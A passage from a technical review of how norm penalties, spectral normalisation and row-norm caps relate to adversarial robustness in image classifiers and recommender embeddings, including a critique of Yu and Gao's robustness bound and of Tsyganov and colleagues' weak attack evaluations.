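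- The network is piecewise linear, and no perturbation within the budget switches any ReLU on or off. J is then the same at every point the attack can reach.
- The attack's loss is the ℓq length of the difference between the logits for the perturbed input and those for the original input. Training adds λ times this loss to the ordinary classification loss.
- The step size tends to infinity, so each step ends on the boundary of the allowed region and depends only on the latest gradient.
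- The exponents p and q are each 1, 2 or ∞.

When J is constant, a perturbation δ changes the logits by Jδ. The largest possible ℓq change is ε‖J‖p→q by the definition of the norm, so the training objective is

classification loss + λε‖J‖p→q,

averaged over the training inputs. The budget affects only the weight of the penalty.

This equality holds for any step size. When the step-size condition is met, each step of the attack is also the same as a step of the paper's adaptive power method.

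The condition on the ReLUs is the hardest to meet, because a single neuron close to switching violates it. Roth and colleagues argue that the correspondence still holds approximately as long as J changes little within the budget. They do not prove this, because the effect of switching a neuron depends on the weights and on which other neurons are active.

### The two-to-infinity case

For p = 2 and q = ∞, the attack starts at a random point within distance ε of the image, because no logit has changed at the image itself. Each step finds the logit that has changed most and moves to the point at distance ε from the image in the direction of that logit's gradient, or in the opposite direction if the logit has fallen. Like the adaptive power method, the attack can settle on a logit whose gradient isn't the longest.

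The penalty is λε times the length of the longest logit gradient. With only a few classes, one backward pass per class gives this length exactly, so no search is needed.

This attack does not use the correct label. Reversing a perturbation changes the sign of Jδ but not its size, so the loss is the same whether the attack raises the correct logit or lowers it. To show how much this matters, we can use the classifier of two-by-two images, which labels the example image "top bar" with a margin of 0.6 over "diagonal". The table lists the margin after steps of length 0.5 in four directions. A negative margin means the prediction has changed.

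| Direction of the step | Margin afterwards |
|---|---|
| raises the "top bar" logit fastest | 0.95 |
| lowers the "top bar" logit fastest | 0.25 |
| raises the cross-entropy loss fastest | −0.02 |
| lowers the lead over "diagonal" fastest | −0.11 |

The steps in the top two rows are equally good for an attack that maximises the largest change in any logit. Neither step changes the prediction, and one makes it more secure. Penalising this change makes the network less sensitive overall, but part of the penalty's effect is to reduce changes that do no harm.

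### Why cross-entropy training is different

Cross-entropy depends on the predicted probabilities. If y is now the index of the correct class, the loss has a slope of pⱼ with respect to the logit of each wrong class j and −(1 − p_y) with respect to the correct logit. Write Jⱼ for the row of the Jacobian that belongs to class j. Backpropagation then gives the input gradient

g = the sum of pⱼ(Jⱼ − J_y) over all wrong classes j.

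If one incorrect class has almost all of the remaining probability, the attack follows the difference between that class's row and the correct class's row. Cross-entropy training therefore acts more like a penalty on row differences than a penalty on the rows themselves.

The row norm still gives an upper limit. For a small ℓ2 budget, the loss rises by about ε‖g‖2, and the triangle inequality gives

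‖g‖2 ≤ (1 − p_y) · maxⱼ ‖Jⱼ − J_y‖2 ≤ 2(1 − p_y) · ‖J‖2→∞.

In the toy classifier, these three quantities are 0.63, 0.72 and 1.45. Training can limit the damage by shrinking the row norm, but also by raising the probability of the correct class or by making the gradients of competing logits more alike. A network trained with cross-entropy can therefore become more robust without a smaller row norm.

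### What the experiments tested

Roth and colleagues trained a seven-layer convolutional network and a larger Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. They compared adversarial training with a local penalty on the spectral norm of the Jacobian at each training image, and with a global penalty on the spectral norms of the weight matrices. They chose the penalty strengths so that plain accuracy was roughly the same as after adversarial training.

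| Training method | Seven-layer network | Wide ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.5% | 96.3% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 budget of 1.75 | 83.6% | 91.8% |
| Local spectral penalty | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Global spectral penalty | 81.5% | – |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 | 82.9% | – |
| Local ∞→2 penalty | 83.0% | – |

The networks trained with a local spectral penalty were about as accurate under ℓ2 attack as the adversarially trained ones, over a range of perturbation sizes. The global penalty lowered accuracy on unperturbed inputs by 12 points but barely improved robustness. Running ten power iterations per update instead of one made no significant difference.

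The paper's plots of singular values show the same pattern. At 200 randomly chosen test images and their perturbed versions, adversarial training and the local penalty greatly reduced the Jacobian's singular values, while the global penalty had almost no effect. The attacks also perturbed images mostly along the directions with the largest singular values. This alignment weakened as the perturbations grew, which fits a theory that assumes a constant Jacobian.

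Networks trained with either of the two successful methods were also much closer to linear around test images, up to about the perturbation size used in training. More of their ReLUs kept the same state when random noise was added to a test image. The effect did not appear around random inputs that did not resemble images, so the two methods mainly changed the network's behavior near the data.

These experiments support a link between adversarial training and the local spectral norm, but they don't test the theorem exactly, because the attacks differed from it in loss and step size. They used cross-entropy and took ten steps, each a fifth of the budget. The step size seems to matter little, because robustness rose with it at first and then levelled off. The difference in loss is a more serious concern, because cross-entropy attacks depend on the label and the spectral norm doesn't.

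The experiments by Roth and colleagues also provide little evidence about the row norm. They tested the 2→2 and ∞→2 norms but no norm with an ℓ∞ output. Their plots show singular values for the Jacobian of the last hidden layer, whose rows correspond to features instead of logits. Smaller singular values in that Jacobian limit the row norm of the full Jacobian only if the last layer's rows do not grow to compensate.

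### Robust networks with large layer norms

Adversarial training does not seem to work by shrinking every layer's norm. *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness* (Liang and Huang, 2021) trained four kinds of convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with three adversarial training methods and compared their layer norms with those of ordinary networks. The adversarially trained networks had norms that were about as large or larger, especially ResNet-18 and SENet-18.

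The norm in this comparison is the maximum absolute row sum, which suits the ℓ∞ attacks in the study. It is only a rough guide to the Euclidean norm of the rows, because for a filter with 576 weights the absolute row sum can be anywhere from 1 to 24 times the Euclidean norm. A larger sum may therefore mean that the rows have larger Euclidean norms or just that their weights are spread more evenly.

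Liang and Huang also added norm penalties to ordinary training. They tried weight decay (a penalty on the sum of all squared weights), a cap on each layer's singular values, and penalties on the largest absolute row sum and column sum. They tested each at four strengths. The table gives robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under AutoAttack, at an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255. At budgets of 4/255 and 8/255, robust accuracy was close to zero for all the networks with penalties.

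| Network | No penalty | Strongest setting of each method | Best of the 12 milder settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 60.2% | 48.8–56.9% | 62.5% |
| ResNet-18 | 37.0% | 20.0–35.2% | 43.2% |
| SENet-18 | 35.7% | 23.5–33.6% | 38.2% |
| RegNetX-200MF | 34.8% | 23.2–29.2% | 34.3% |

The strongest setting of every method reduced robust accuracy on every network. Of the 48 milder settings, 22 improved it, though none did on RegNetX. Picking the best of twelve settings exaggerates the gains. The results are strong evidence that reducing layer norms does not make an ordinary network robust, but they do not show that every norm penalty lowers robust accuracy.

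A natural reply is that layer norms are the wrong thing to measure, since robustness depends on margins and on the network's behaviour near the data. Liang and Huang themselves prove that if inputs of different classes are always more than 2ε apart, a network can have an arbitrarily large Lipschitz constant and still classify every input correctly under all perturbations up to ε. Such a network can be steep between the classes, where there are no inputs. The experiments by Roth and colleagues support this explanation, because adversarial training changed the networks near test images and not elsewhere.

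The part about margins remains untested. Rescaling a network's logits changes its norms and margins together, and the two-point example shows that adversarial training can favour ever larger weights. But Liang and Huang report no margins, so their comparison cannot show whether the ratio of margin to norm rose or fell. Their norms also leave out batch normalisation, which standard ResNets apply after each convolution and which can cancel a change in the filters' scale.

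The reply explains how a robust network can have large layer norms, but it also makes those norms a poor measure of robustness. A network with large layer norms may resist every known attack and still get a tiny certified radius from a product of norms, because the product bounds the network's worst behaviour over all inputs.

Liang and Huang also attacked a published network with orthogonal convolutions. It classified only 8.4 per cent of images correctly at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, compared with 59.5 per cent for the best adversarially trained networks of the time. An ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 can have a Euclidean length of 1.74, about 12 times the budget of 36/255 commonly used to certify networks with orthogonal convolutions. The low score shows that small spectral norms do not protect against perturbations this large, but it doesn't contradict certificates for smaller ones.

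### Limiting norms during adversarial training

Limiting norms can still help a network that also trains on perturbed images. Adversarially trained networks often resist attacks much better on training images than on test images. In *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018) addressed this problem with spectral normalisation, which rescales each layer's weights to control its spectral norm.

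Spectral normalisation raised the CIFAR-10 test accuracy of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, by 9 percentage points under a single-step attack and 11 points under an iterative one. Both attacks used an ℓ2 budget of 2.44. The gain was 4 points with a third method, which penalises the size of the perturbation instead of capping it. Test performance also improved in almost all of the paper's experiments with other networks and datasets.

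Farnia and colleagues support the method with a bound on the gap between training and test performance under attack. The bound grows with the product of the layers' spectral norms. It assumes smooth activations, which excludes ReLU, and a loss gradient of length at least κ at every input within the budget. The adversarial part of the bound contains ε/κ, so it becomes very large if the gradient is close to zero at any of these inputs, which can happen when a network is confident and correct.

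The gains do not contradict Liang and Huang's results. Liang and Huang relied on penalties for robustness, without any perturbed images, whereas Farnia and colleagues obtained it through adversarial training and used normalisation to help it carry over to new images. Spectral normalisation also caps the row norm, but the experiments cannot show whether shorter rows contributed to the gains.

Even in ordinary training, the effect of a penalty depends on which layers it covers. Yang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Spectral regularization for adversarially-robust representation learning*, penalised the spectral norms of all layers except the last. They started from a row-difference bound, which does not improve when the whole last layer shrinks, because the leads and the row differences shrink in proportion. In a small test problem with two inputs, penalising every layer mostly shrank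 the last layer and hardly moved the decision boundary. Exempting the last layer from the penalty widened the gap between the boundary and the data.

The same was true for a network with 2,000 hidden units on MNIST. When the last layer was left out of the penalty, accuracy fell less and the smallest perturbations that an attack could find were larger on average. Yang and colleagues measured this on 1,000 test images with an attack that uses only the network's outputs. The attack gives an upper bound on the distance to the decision boundary, so the result does not guarantee robustness.

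### Weights concentrated in a few rows

The distribution of weights within a layer also affects its operator norms. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, by Barsbey and colleagues, studies layers in which a few rows or singular values account for most of the weight. Such layers are easy to compress because deleting the other rows or singular values reduces accuracy only slightly. The paper bounds the maximum absolute row sum and the spectral norm in terms of this concentration and the Frobenius norm. For a fixed Frobenius norm, greater concentration generally allows larger operator norms.

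A similar argument applies to the row norm. The squared Frobenius norm is the sum of the squared row lengths, so if k rows have equal length and the rest are zero,

‖W‖2→∞ = ‖W‖F / √k.

If a matrix has 400 rows of equal norm, concentrating the same Frobenius norm equally in only four rows makes the largest row norm ten times as large.

Barsbey and colleagues concentrated weight in a few rows with the group lasso, which penalises the sum of the rows' ℓ2 lengths. For a fixed Frobenius norm, this sum is smallest when all the weight is in one row, which is also when the row norm is largest. A penalty on the longest row would instead favour rows of equal length, which give the smallest row norm for the same Frobenius norm.

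In fully connected networks, convolutional networks and transformers, robust accuracy fell as the weights became more concentrated. Adversarial training, with perturbed images making up half of each batch, made all the networks more robust, but those with more concentrated weights were still more vulnerable than the others. In a network with two hidden layers, the paper's theoretical bound had a correlation of 0.947 with the measured increase in loss under attack.

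This high correlation and Liang and Huang's finding come from different comparisons, so they may not conflict. Barsbey and colleagues varied one property within the same kind of network and, in their fully connected networks, held the Frobenius norm fixed. Liang and Huang compared training methods, which can change margins, scale and local behaviour at once. Barsbey and colleagues also found that their global bounds correlated strongly with estimates of local Lipschitz constants, so a global norm can be informative when networks differ in little else.

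Concentrated weights also made networks more vulnerable to universal perturbations, single changes that fool a network on many images. Raising the Frobenius norm without concentrating the weights increased vulnerability to ordinary attacks but not to universal ones. The paper attributes the vulnerability to universal perturbations to a few directions that the network is highly sensitive to, regardless of the image.

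Making the longest rows more equal in length may reduce the damage from pruning. Barsbey and colleagues penalised differences in norm among the largest 5 per cent of filters in each layer, and chose how many filters to remove from each layer according to how concentrated its weights were. Together, these changes helped adversarially trained networks keep more of their plain and robust accuracy after pruning.

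## Does constraining or penalising the norm make networks more robust?

Networks trained with a cap or a penalty on row norms have done slightly better in a few tests, but these tests are weak evidence that the norm caused the improvement. Yu and Gao capped the row norms in every layer and measured accuracy under random noise, which lowers accuracy far less than an adversarial attack of the same size. Tsyganov and colleagues penalised the row norm of a Jacobian whose rows correspond to input values instead of logits, and attacked the networks with only one or two gradient steps. A cap also can't guarantee robustness by itself, because any ReLU network can be made to satisfy any cap without changing its predictions.

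### Caps on each neuron's weights

Row caps entered neural network training alongside dropout, a method that switches off random units during training so that units don't rely too much on each other. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012) replaced weight decay with a limit on the length of each hidden unit's incoming weight vector. *Dropout* (2014), by Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, used the same limit, called the max-norm constraint, which caps each layer's 2→∞ norm.

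After each gradient step, a program enforces the cap by scaling any row longer than c down to length c. With c = 1, the row (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8), while (0.3, 0.4) stays as it is. Correcting one row doesn't affect the others, so the result is the closest matrix, in Frobenius norm, that satisfies the cap. Making the same correction for a cap on the spectral norm requires computing the layer's singular values.

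Dropout was meant to reduce overfitting, in which a network does much better on its training data than on new data. Srivastava and colleagues used it to improve results in vision, speech recognition, document classification and computational biology. These were gains in ordinary accuracy, so they don't show whether dropout makes networks more robust to adversarial attacks.

### Why a cap excludes no classifier

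A cap on the row norms of the weight matrices does not rule out any classifier, however fragile, because a ReLU network can be rescaled to satisfy it. For example, suppose the rows in a three-layer network have twice the allowed norm. Halving all the weights satisfies the cap. If the biases of the first, second and third layers are also multiplied by 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the logits shrink to an eighth of their size and keep their order, so every prediction and decision boundary stays the same.

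A cap on the two-to-infinity norm can affect robustness only by changing the network that training produces. Like last-layer normalisation, it can push training to improve the directions of a weight matrix's rows instead of increasing their lengths. But the rows can still all point in the same direction, so the same cap allows steeper functions in wider networks.

Liu, Cui and Chan (2020), in *Improve Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks*, trace a different problem with weight decay to the way ReLU networks can shift scale between layers. If a hidden ReLU has one incoming weight of 4 and one outgoing weight of 1, changing both to 2 leaves the function unchanged but lowers the sum of squares from 17 to 8. Training can reduce the penalty this way without making the network less sensitive to its input. They propose a penalty that stays the same under such shifts and is an upper bound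 on the network's input gradient. They report that it improves both generalisation and adversarial robustness.

Liang and Huang, by contrast, found that strong penalties on layer norms reduced robustness. The two results may not conflict, because a bound on the gradient of the whole network is closer to what an attack exploits than the norms of separate layers are. Direct comparisons would help, but Guo, Chen and colleagues (2020) noted that few existed for regularisers of this kind.

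### Yu and Gao's robustness radii

Yu and Gao apply the same cap c to every layer, including the last, and leave the biases unconstrained. They support this with a geometric argument and a lower bound on robustness.

The geometric argument is that capping the norm at c makes the network smoother. The graph of a ReLU network with one output consists of flat faces, and crossing from one face to the next switches a single ReLU on or off. In a network with one hidden layer, this changes the gradient by the neuron's outgoing weight times its incoming row, a vector of length at most c². For c = 0.2 the change is at most 0.04, so the graph bends by at most 2.3 degrees at each edge. Yu and Gao's formula is looser and allows 11.4 degrees. However, many small bends can add up to a steep slope, and with 784 hidden neurons the gradient can reach a length of 1.12.

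The lower bound concerns the average radius of the largest ball around each training image in which the network's label stays the same. Misclassified images count as zero. For networks with one hidden layer, the bound rests on a lemma that a perturbation δ changes no output by more than

c² · ‖δ‖2.

The lemma is false because it lacks a factor of √n, where n is the number of hidden units. The correct bound is √n · c²‖δ‖2, which the earlier network with identical hidden rows reaches. The lemma also conflicts with the paper's bound for a product of two square matrices, which includes the factor. For deeper networks, Yu and Gao correctly reason that the Euclidean change in each hidden layer can be √n times the largest single change, but their stated bound again omits one factor of √n.

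The second gap in the proof is the assumption that the output of the ReLU network changes no more than the output of the same network without ReLUs. That isn't always true, because a ReLU can block one of two hidden changes that would otherwise cancel. The corrected bound avoids this by using only the sizes of the hidden changes.

Yu and Gao apply the lemma to networks with 784 hidden units that distinguish zeros from ones in MNIST. If an image's correct class leads by T, its cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e^(−T)), which is at least ln 2 − T/2. A low average loss therefore implies a large average lead. Dividing the lead by twice the supposed limit on each output gives

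average radius ≥ (accuracy × ln 2 − loss) / c².

The correct denominator is √n · c², and √784 is 28, so the guaranteed radii are 28 times smaller than the reported ones.

| Row cap | Training accuracy | Loss | Reported radius | Corrected radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 99.96% | 0.3097 | 9.579 | 0.34 |
| 0.3 | 99.94% | 0.2945 | 4.424 | 0.16 |

A rough check shows that the larger reported average radius, 9.579, is impossible. The network gives a single label throughout each ball, so balls around images with different labels cannot overlap, and a typical zero and a typical one would have to be at least 19 apart. The pixel values of MNIST images have a mean square of about 0.11, so a typical image has a length of about √(784 × 0.11), or 9.3. Since no pixel value is negative, two images of that length can be at most 9.3 × √2, or about 13, apart.

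The corrected radii are probably too pessimistic, because they assume the worst arrangement of rows. The mixed-norm bound with a last-layer switch would use the first layer's actual spectral norm. For c = 0.2 and rows at the cap, that norm can be anywhere from 0.2 to 5.6. Random rows would give a norm of about 0.4 and an average radius of about 4.8. Training may well raise the norm, since a network with only two classes gains from hidden rows that point in similar directions. A single run of power iteration on the trained weights would have given a far more informative estimate than the cap.

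In the abstract of the journal version, *Improve Robustness and Accuracy of Deep Neural Network with L2,∞ Normalization*, Yu and Gao (2023) still claim a lower bound on this measure in terms of the row norm. Any valid bound that uses only the row norms and the width must include the missing factor.

### Tests with random noise

Yu and Gao also trained six networks on all ten MNIST digits, each with two hidden layers of 784 units. One had no regularisation, one had an ℓ1 penalty on its weights, and four had row caps. At test time, Yu and Gao added independent Gaussian noise to every pixel, with a standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.5. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

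| Network | No noise | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.88 | 96.09 | 95.23 | 93.57 | 90.09 | 85.35 |
| ℓ1 penalty | 97.64 | 97.19 | 96.63 | 95.97 | 90.98 | 86.67 |
| Row cap 0.2 | 96.89 | 96.61 | 95.81 | 94.37 | 91.37 | 87.02 |
| Row cap 0.3 | 97.50 | 97.03 | 96.78 | 95.25 | 91.46 | 86.22 |
| Row cap 0.4 | 97.91 | 97.61 | 96.97 | 95.66 | 90.78 | 85.87 |
| Row cap 0.5 | 97.79 | 97.49 | 96.52 | 94.29 | 90.23 | 85.62 |

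Every capped network was more accurate than the standard one at every noise level, and the tightest cap did best under the strongest noise. But its advantage over the standard network at that level was only 1.67 percentage points, against 1.32 for the ℓ1 penalty. The networks with caps of 0.4 and 0.5 lost slightly more accuracy between no noise and the strongest noise than the standard network did, about 12 points against 11.5. They were still more accurate under the strongest noise only because they were more accurate without noise. The paper gives one result per network, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

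Random noise is a poor substitute for an attack. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each of 784 pixels has a Euclidean length of about 14, more than a typical MNIST image. But as long as the network stays close to linear, only the component of the noise along a logit's gradient g changes that logit, typically by 0.5‖g‖2. An adversary can produce the same change with a perturbation of length 0.5 along g. An accuracy of 87 per cent under noise of length 14 therefore gives no reason to expect any resistance to attacks of that length.

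In the second experiment, Yu and Gao trained ten fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, with hidden layers of 2,048 and 1,024 units, to see whether row caps reduce overfitting. This experiment included no noise or attacks.

| Regularisation | Accuracy at three settings |
|---|---|
| None | 72.21% (one network) |
| ℓ1 penalty | 52.95%, 67.16%, 73.68% |
| ℓ2 penalty | 61.51%, 74.56%, 72.17% |
| Row cap | 73.36%, 74.52%, 73.49% |

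The best row cap raised accuracy by 2.3 points, but the best ordinary ℓ2 penalty did just as well. Accuracy appears to depend less on the choice of cap than on the strength of a penalty, but the caps ranged only from 0.4 to 0.6, while the strengths of each penalty differed by a factor of 100.

### A penalty on the Jacobian

A penalty on the Jacobian acts on the whole network near each training image, so the rescaling between layers that weakens weight decay has no effect on it. Tsyganov and colleagues add such a penalty to the cross-entropy loss and minimise

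cross-entropy + λ‖J‖²,

where J is the Jacobian at the training image and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They compare four norms, including the 2→∞ norm, which they estimate with their method TwINEst. Their motivation is the theorem by Roth and colleagues that links Jacobian norms to adversarial training.

Tsyganov and colleagues trained WideResNet-16-10 for 200 epochs on CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet, which contains 64×64 photographs, and attacked it in two ways at a budget of 2/255. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step, which changes every input value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps, here two. The table gives accuracy in per cent over three training runs, with the spread the paper reports, and the stable rank of the Jacobian, which is its squared Frobenius norm divided by its squared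 spectral norm.

| Dataset and measure | No penalty | Frobenius | Spectral | Infinity | 2→∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, plain | 75.5 ± 0.2 | 75.7 ± 0.5 | 75.7 ± 0.3 | 75.8 ± 0.4 | 77.3 ± 0.1 |
| CIFAR-100, FGSM | 24.4 ± 0.6 | 23.5 ± 0.2 | 23.3 ± 0.7 | 23.7 ± 0.7 | 26.9 ± 0.5 |
| CIFAR-100, PGD | 11.7 ± 0.3 | 13.3 ± 0.2 | 11.3 ± 0.4 | 11.1 ± 0.2 | 14.5 ± 0.5 |
| CIFAR-100, stable rank | 32.0 ± 1.1 | 31.6 ± 0.2 | 32.0 ± 1.0 | 30.7 ± 1.2 | 18.3 ± 0.8 |
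| Tiny ImageNet, plain | 57.8 ± 1.3 | 58.6 ± 0.3 | 57.4 ± 0.8 | 57.1 ± 0.7 | 59.6 ± 0.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet, FGSM | 30.4 ± 0.3 | 31.1 ± 0.2 | 30.0 ± 1.1 | 29.6 ± 1.4 | 31.0 ± 1.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet, PGD | 20.2 ± 0.1 | 20.7 ± 0.5 | 20.0 ± 0.5 | 19.7 ± 1.0 | 23.4 ± 0.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet, stable rank | 30.9 ± 4.3 | 27.8 ± 0.9 | 28.2 ± 0.3 | 28.8 ± 0.9 | 24.9 ± 0.3 |

The 2→∞ penalty gave the highest plain accuracy and the highest accuracy under PGD on both datasets. It raised accuracy under PGD by 2.8 points on CIFAR-100 and 3.2 on Tiny ImageNet, well beyond the reported spread. Higher plain accuracy explains only part of these gains. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under PGD was 15 per cent of plain accuracy without a penalty and 19 per cent with it. For FGSM on Tiny ImageNet, the same ratio fell slightly, from 53 to 52 per cent, so the small gain there came entirely from higher plain accuracy.

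Applying the penalty only once every 50 training steps added almost nothing to the training time and still raised accuracy on unperturbed CIFAR-100 images by up to one percentage point.

The comparison with the other norms is less convincing, because the spectral penalty seems to have been too weak to have any effect. On CIFAR-100 it left the stable rank at 32.0 and changed plain accuracy by 0.2 points. By contrast, the local spectral penalty that Roth and colleagues used made networks about as robust as adversarial training did. The same λ also gives penalties of different strengths for different norms. At a stable rank of 32, for example, the squared Frobenius norm is 32 times the squared spectral norm. The hyperparameter list for the image experiments omits the values of λ, so readers can't tell whether each penalty was tested at a suitable strength.

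### Rows for pixels instead of logits

In this experiment, Tsyganov and colleagues give the Jacobian one row per input value. The rest of this subject uses one row per logit, and under that convention they penalise the 1→2 norm, not the two-to-infinity norm that limits how far a single logit can move.

The penalised norm measures the effect of the most influential input value on all the logits together, so it suits attacks with an ℓ1 limit. FGSM has an ℓ∞ limit and can change every input value at once. At the same ε, an ℓ∞ perturbation can always move the logits at least as far as an ℓ1 perturbation, and up to 3,072 times as far for a CIFAR-100 image. The theorem by Roth and colleagues would connect this penalty to training against ℓ1 attacks that maximise the Euclidean change in the logits, but it doesn't predict any particular benefit against FGSM or PGD.

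A penalty on the longest column can shrink weights that have no effect on robustness. In the classifier of two-by-two images, the top left pixel has a weight of 1 for all three classes, so its column has length 1.73, while the other three columns have length 1. The penalty would therefore start by shrinking the top left pixel's weights. But this pixel raises all three logits equally, so it can't change any prediction, and shrinking its weights would not make the classifier more robust.

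Penalising the length of the longest logit gradient would require the transposed Jacobian, and an ℓ2 attack would be the natural test. TwINEst could estimate the two-to-infinity norm of the transpose just as easily, since it uses products with both the matrix and its transpose. The spectral and Frobenius norms are the same for a matrix and its transpose.

The measured gains still need an explanation. Limiting the most influential input values may discourage the network from relying on a few pixels, which would help it classify new images and incidentally make attacks a little harder. The rise in plain accuracy fits this account. The stable rank fell from 32.0 to 18.3 on CIFAR-100, which shows that the penalty changed the Jacobian's shape. It doesn't show whether the Jacobian became smaller, because multiplying J by a constant leaves the stable rank unchanged.

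### What one or two steps can show

Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on true robustness, and the bound is loose when the attack uses few steps. On CIFAR-100, moving from the one-step to the two-step attack reduced accuracy from 24.4 to 11.7 per cent without a penalty and from 26.9 to 14.5 per cent with the 2→∞ penalty. Drops this large suggest that further steps would cause many more images to be misclassified.

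A stronger attack might preserve the accuracy gap between the two networks, or it might bring both accuracies close to zero. The second outcome is a serious possibility, because Liang and Huang tested norm penalties on CIFAR-10, an easier dataset, and found that they sometimes helped against AutoAttack at 1/255 but left accuracy close to zero at 4/255.

Results from attacks with only a few steps are especially hard to interpret for a network trained with a Jacobian penalty. The penalty flattens the network at the training images, and a gradient attack on a similar image begins by following the slope at that image. If the network is flat there but steep a short distance away, one or two steps may go in a poor direction while a longer search would succeed. Tests with many steps, random restarts and attacks that don't use gradients would show whether this had happened.

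Even taken at face value, the gain is modest. At a budget of two brightness levels, the best CIFAR-100 network still misclassified 85.5 per cent of images under the two-step attack. The table includes no adversarially trained networks, with or without the penalty. Guo and colleagues note that adding regularisers to adversarial training can make networks more robust than adversarial training alone, so combining it with this penalty would be worth testing.

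### Attacks on learned embeddings

The paper's other application is a recommender system, which predicts how much each user will like each item. The model, UltraGCN, learns an embedding, a list of numbers, for every user and every item. A user's predicted score for an item is the inner product of their two embeddings. If the rows of U are the user embeddings and the rows of V are the item embeddings, the scores form the matrix UVᵀ, with one row per user.

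Tsyganov and colleagues replaced the model's usual weight decay with a penalty on the squared 2→∞ norm of the score matrix UVᵀ, which acts on the user whose row of scores has the largest Euclidean norm. They expected this to stop the model from overfitting to a small group of popular users. They compared it with ordinary weight decay and with a penalty on the squared 2→∞ norms of U and V separately, which is close to the max-norm of matrix factorization. They tested all three on MovieLens-1M (films), Yelp2018 (local businesses) and CiteULike (scientific articles).

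The attack changes the model's learned parameters, not its inputs, by adding a perturbation of size ε to each embedding matrix in the direction that raises the loss fastest. An adversary with that access could rewrite the recommendations directly. Real attackers are more likely to create fake accounts or ratings, which affect the embeddings only through training. Without an attack, the three methods ranked items about equally well. Under moderate and strong perturbations, the penalty on UVᵀ preserved the rankings best on average over five runs on all three datasets.

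Differences in the magnitude of the embeddings could explain some of this advantage, because the comparison doesn't control for them. Doubling every embedding multiplies all scores by four and leaves every ranking unchanged, but halves the relative size of a fixed perturbation, so a method that produces larger embeddings will look more robust in this test. The training settings also differed. On MovieLens-1M, the learning rate was 0.01 with the penalty on UVᵀ, 0.001 with weight decay and 0.0001 with the separate penalties. On Yelp2018, the embeddings had 64 dimensions with weight decay and 128 with the other two methods.

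The results also aren't what one would expect from the operator norms. If one user's embedding changes by δ, no score can change by more than ‖V‖2→∞ · ‖δ‖2. The same bound holds for a change to an item's embedding, with U in place of V. The separate penalties on U and V target these two norms directly, yet training with the penalty on UVᵀ gave more robustness to attack.
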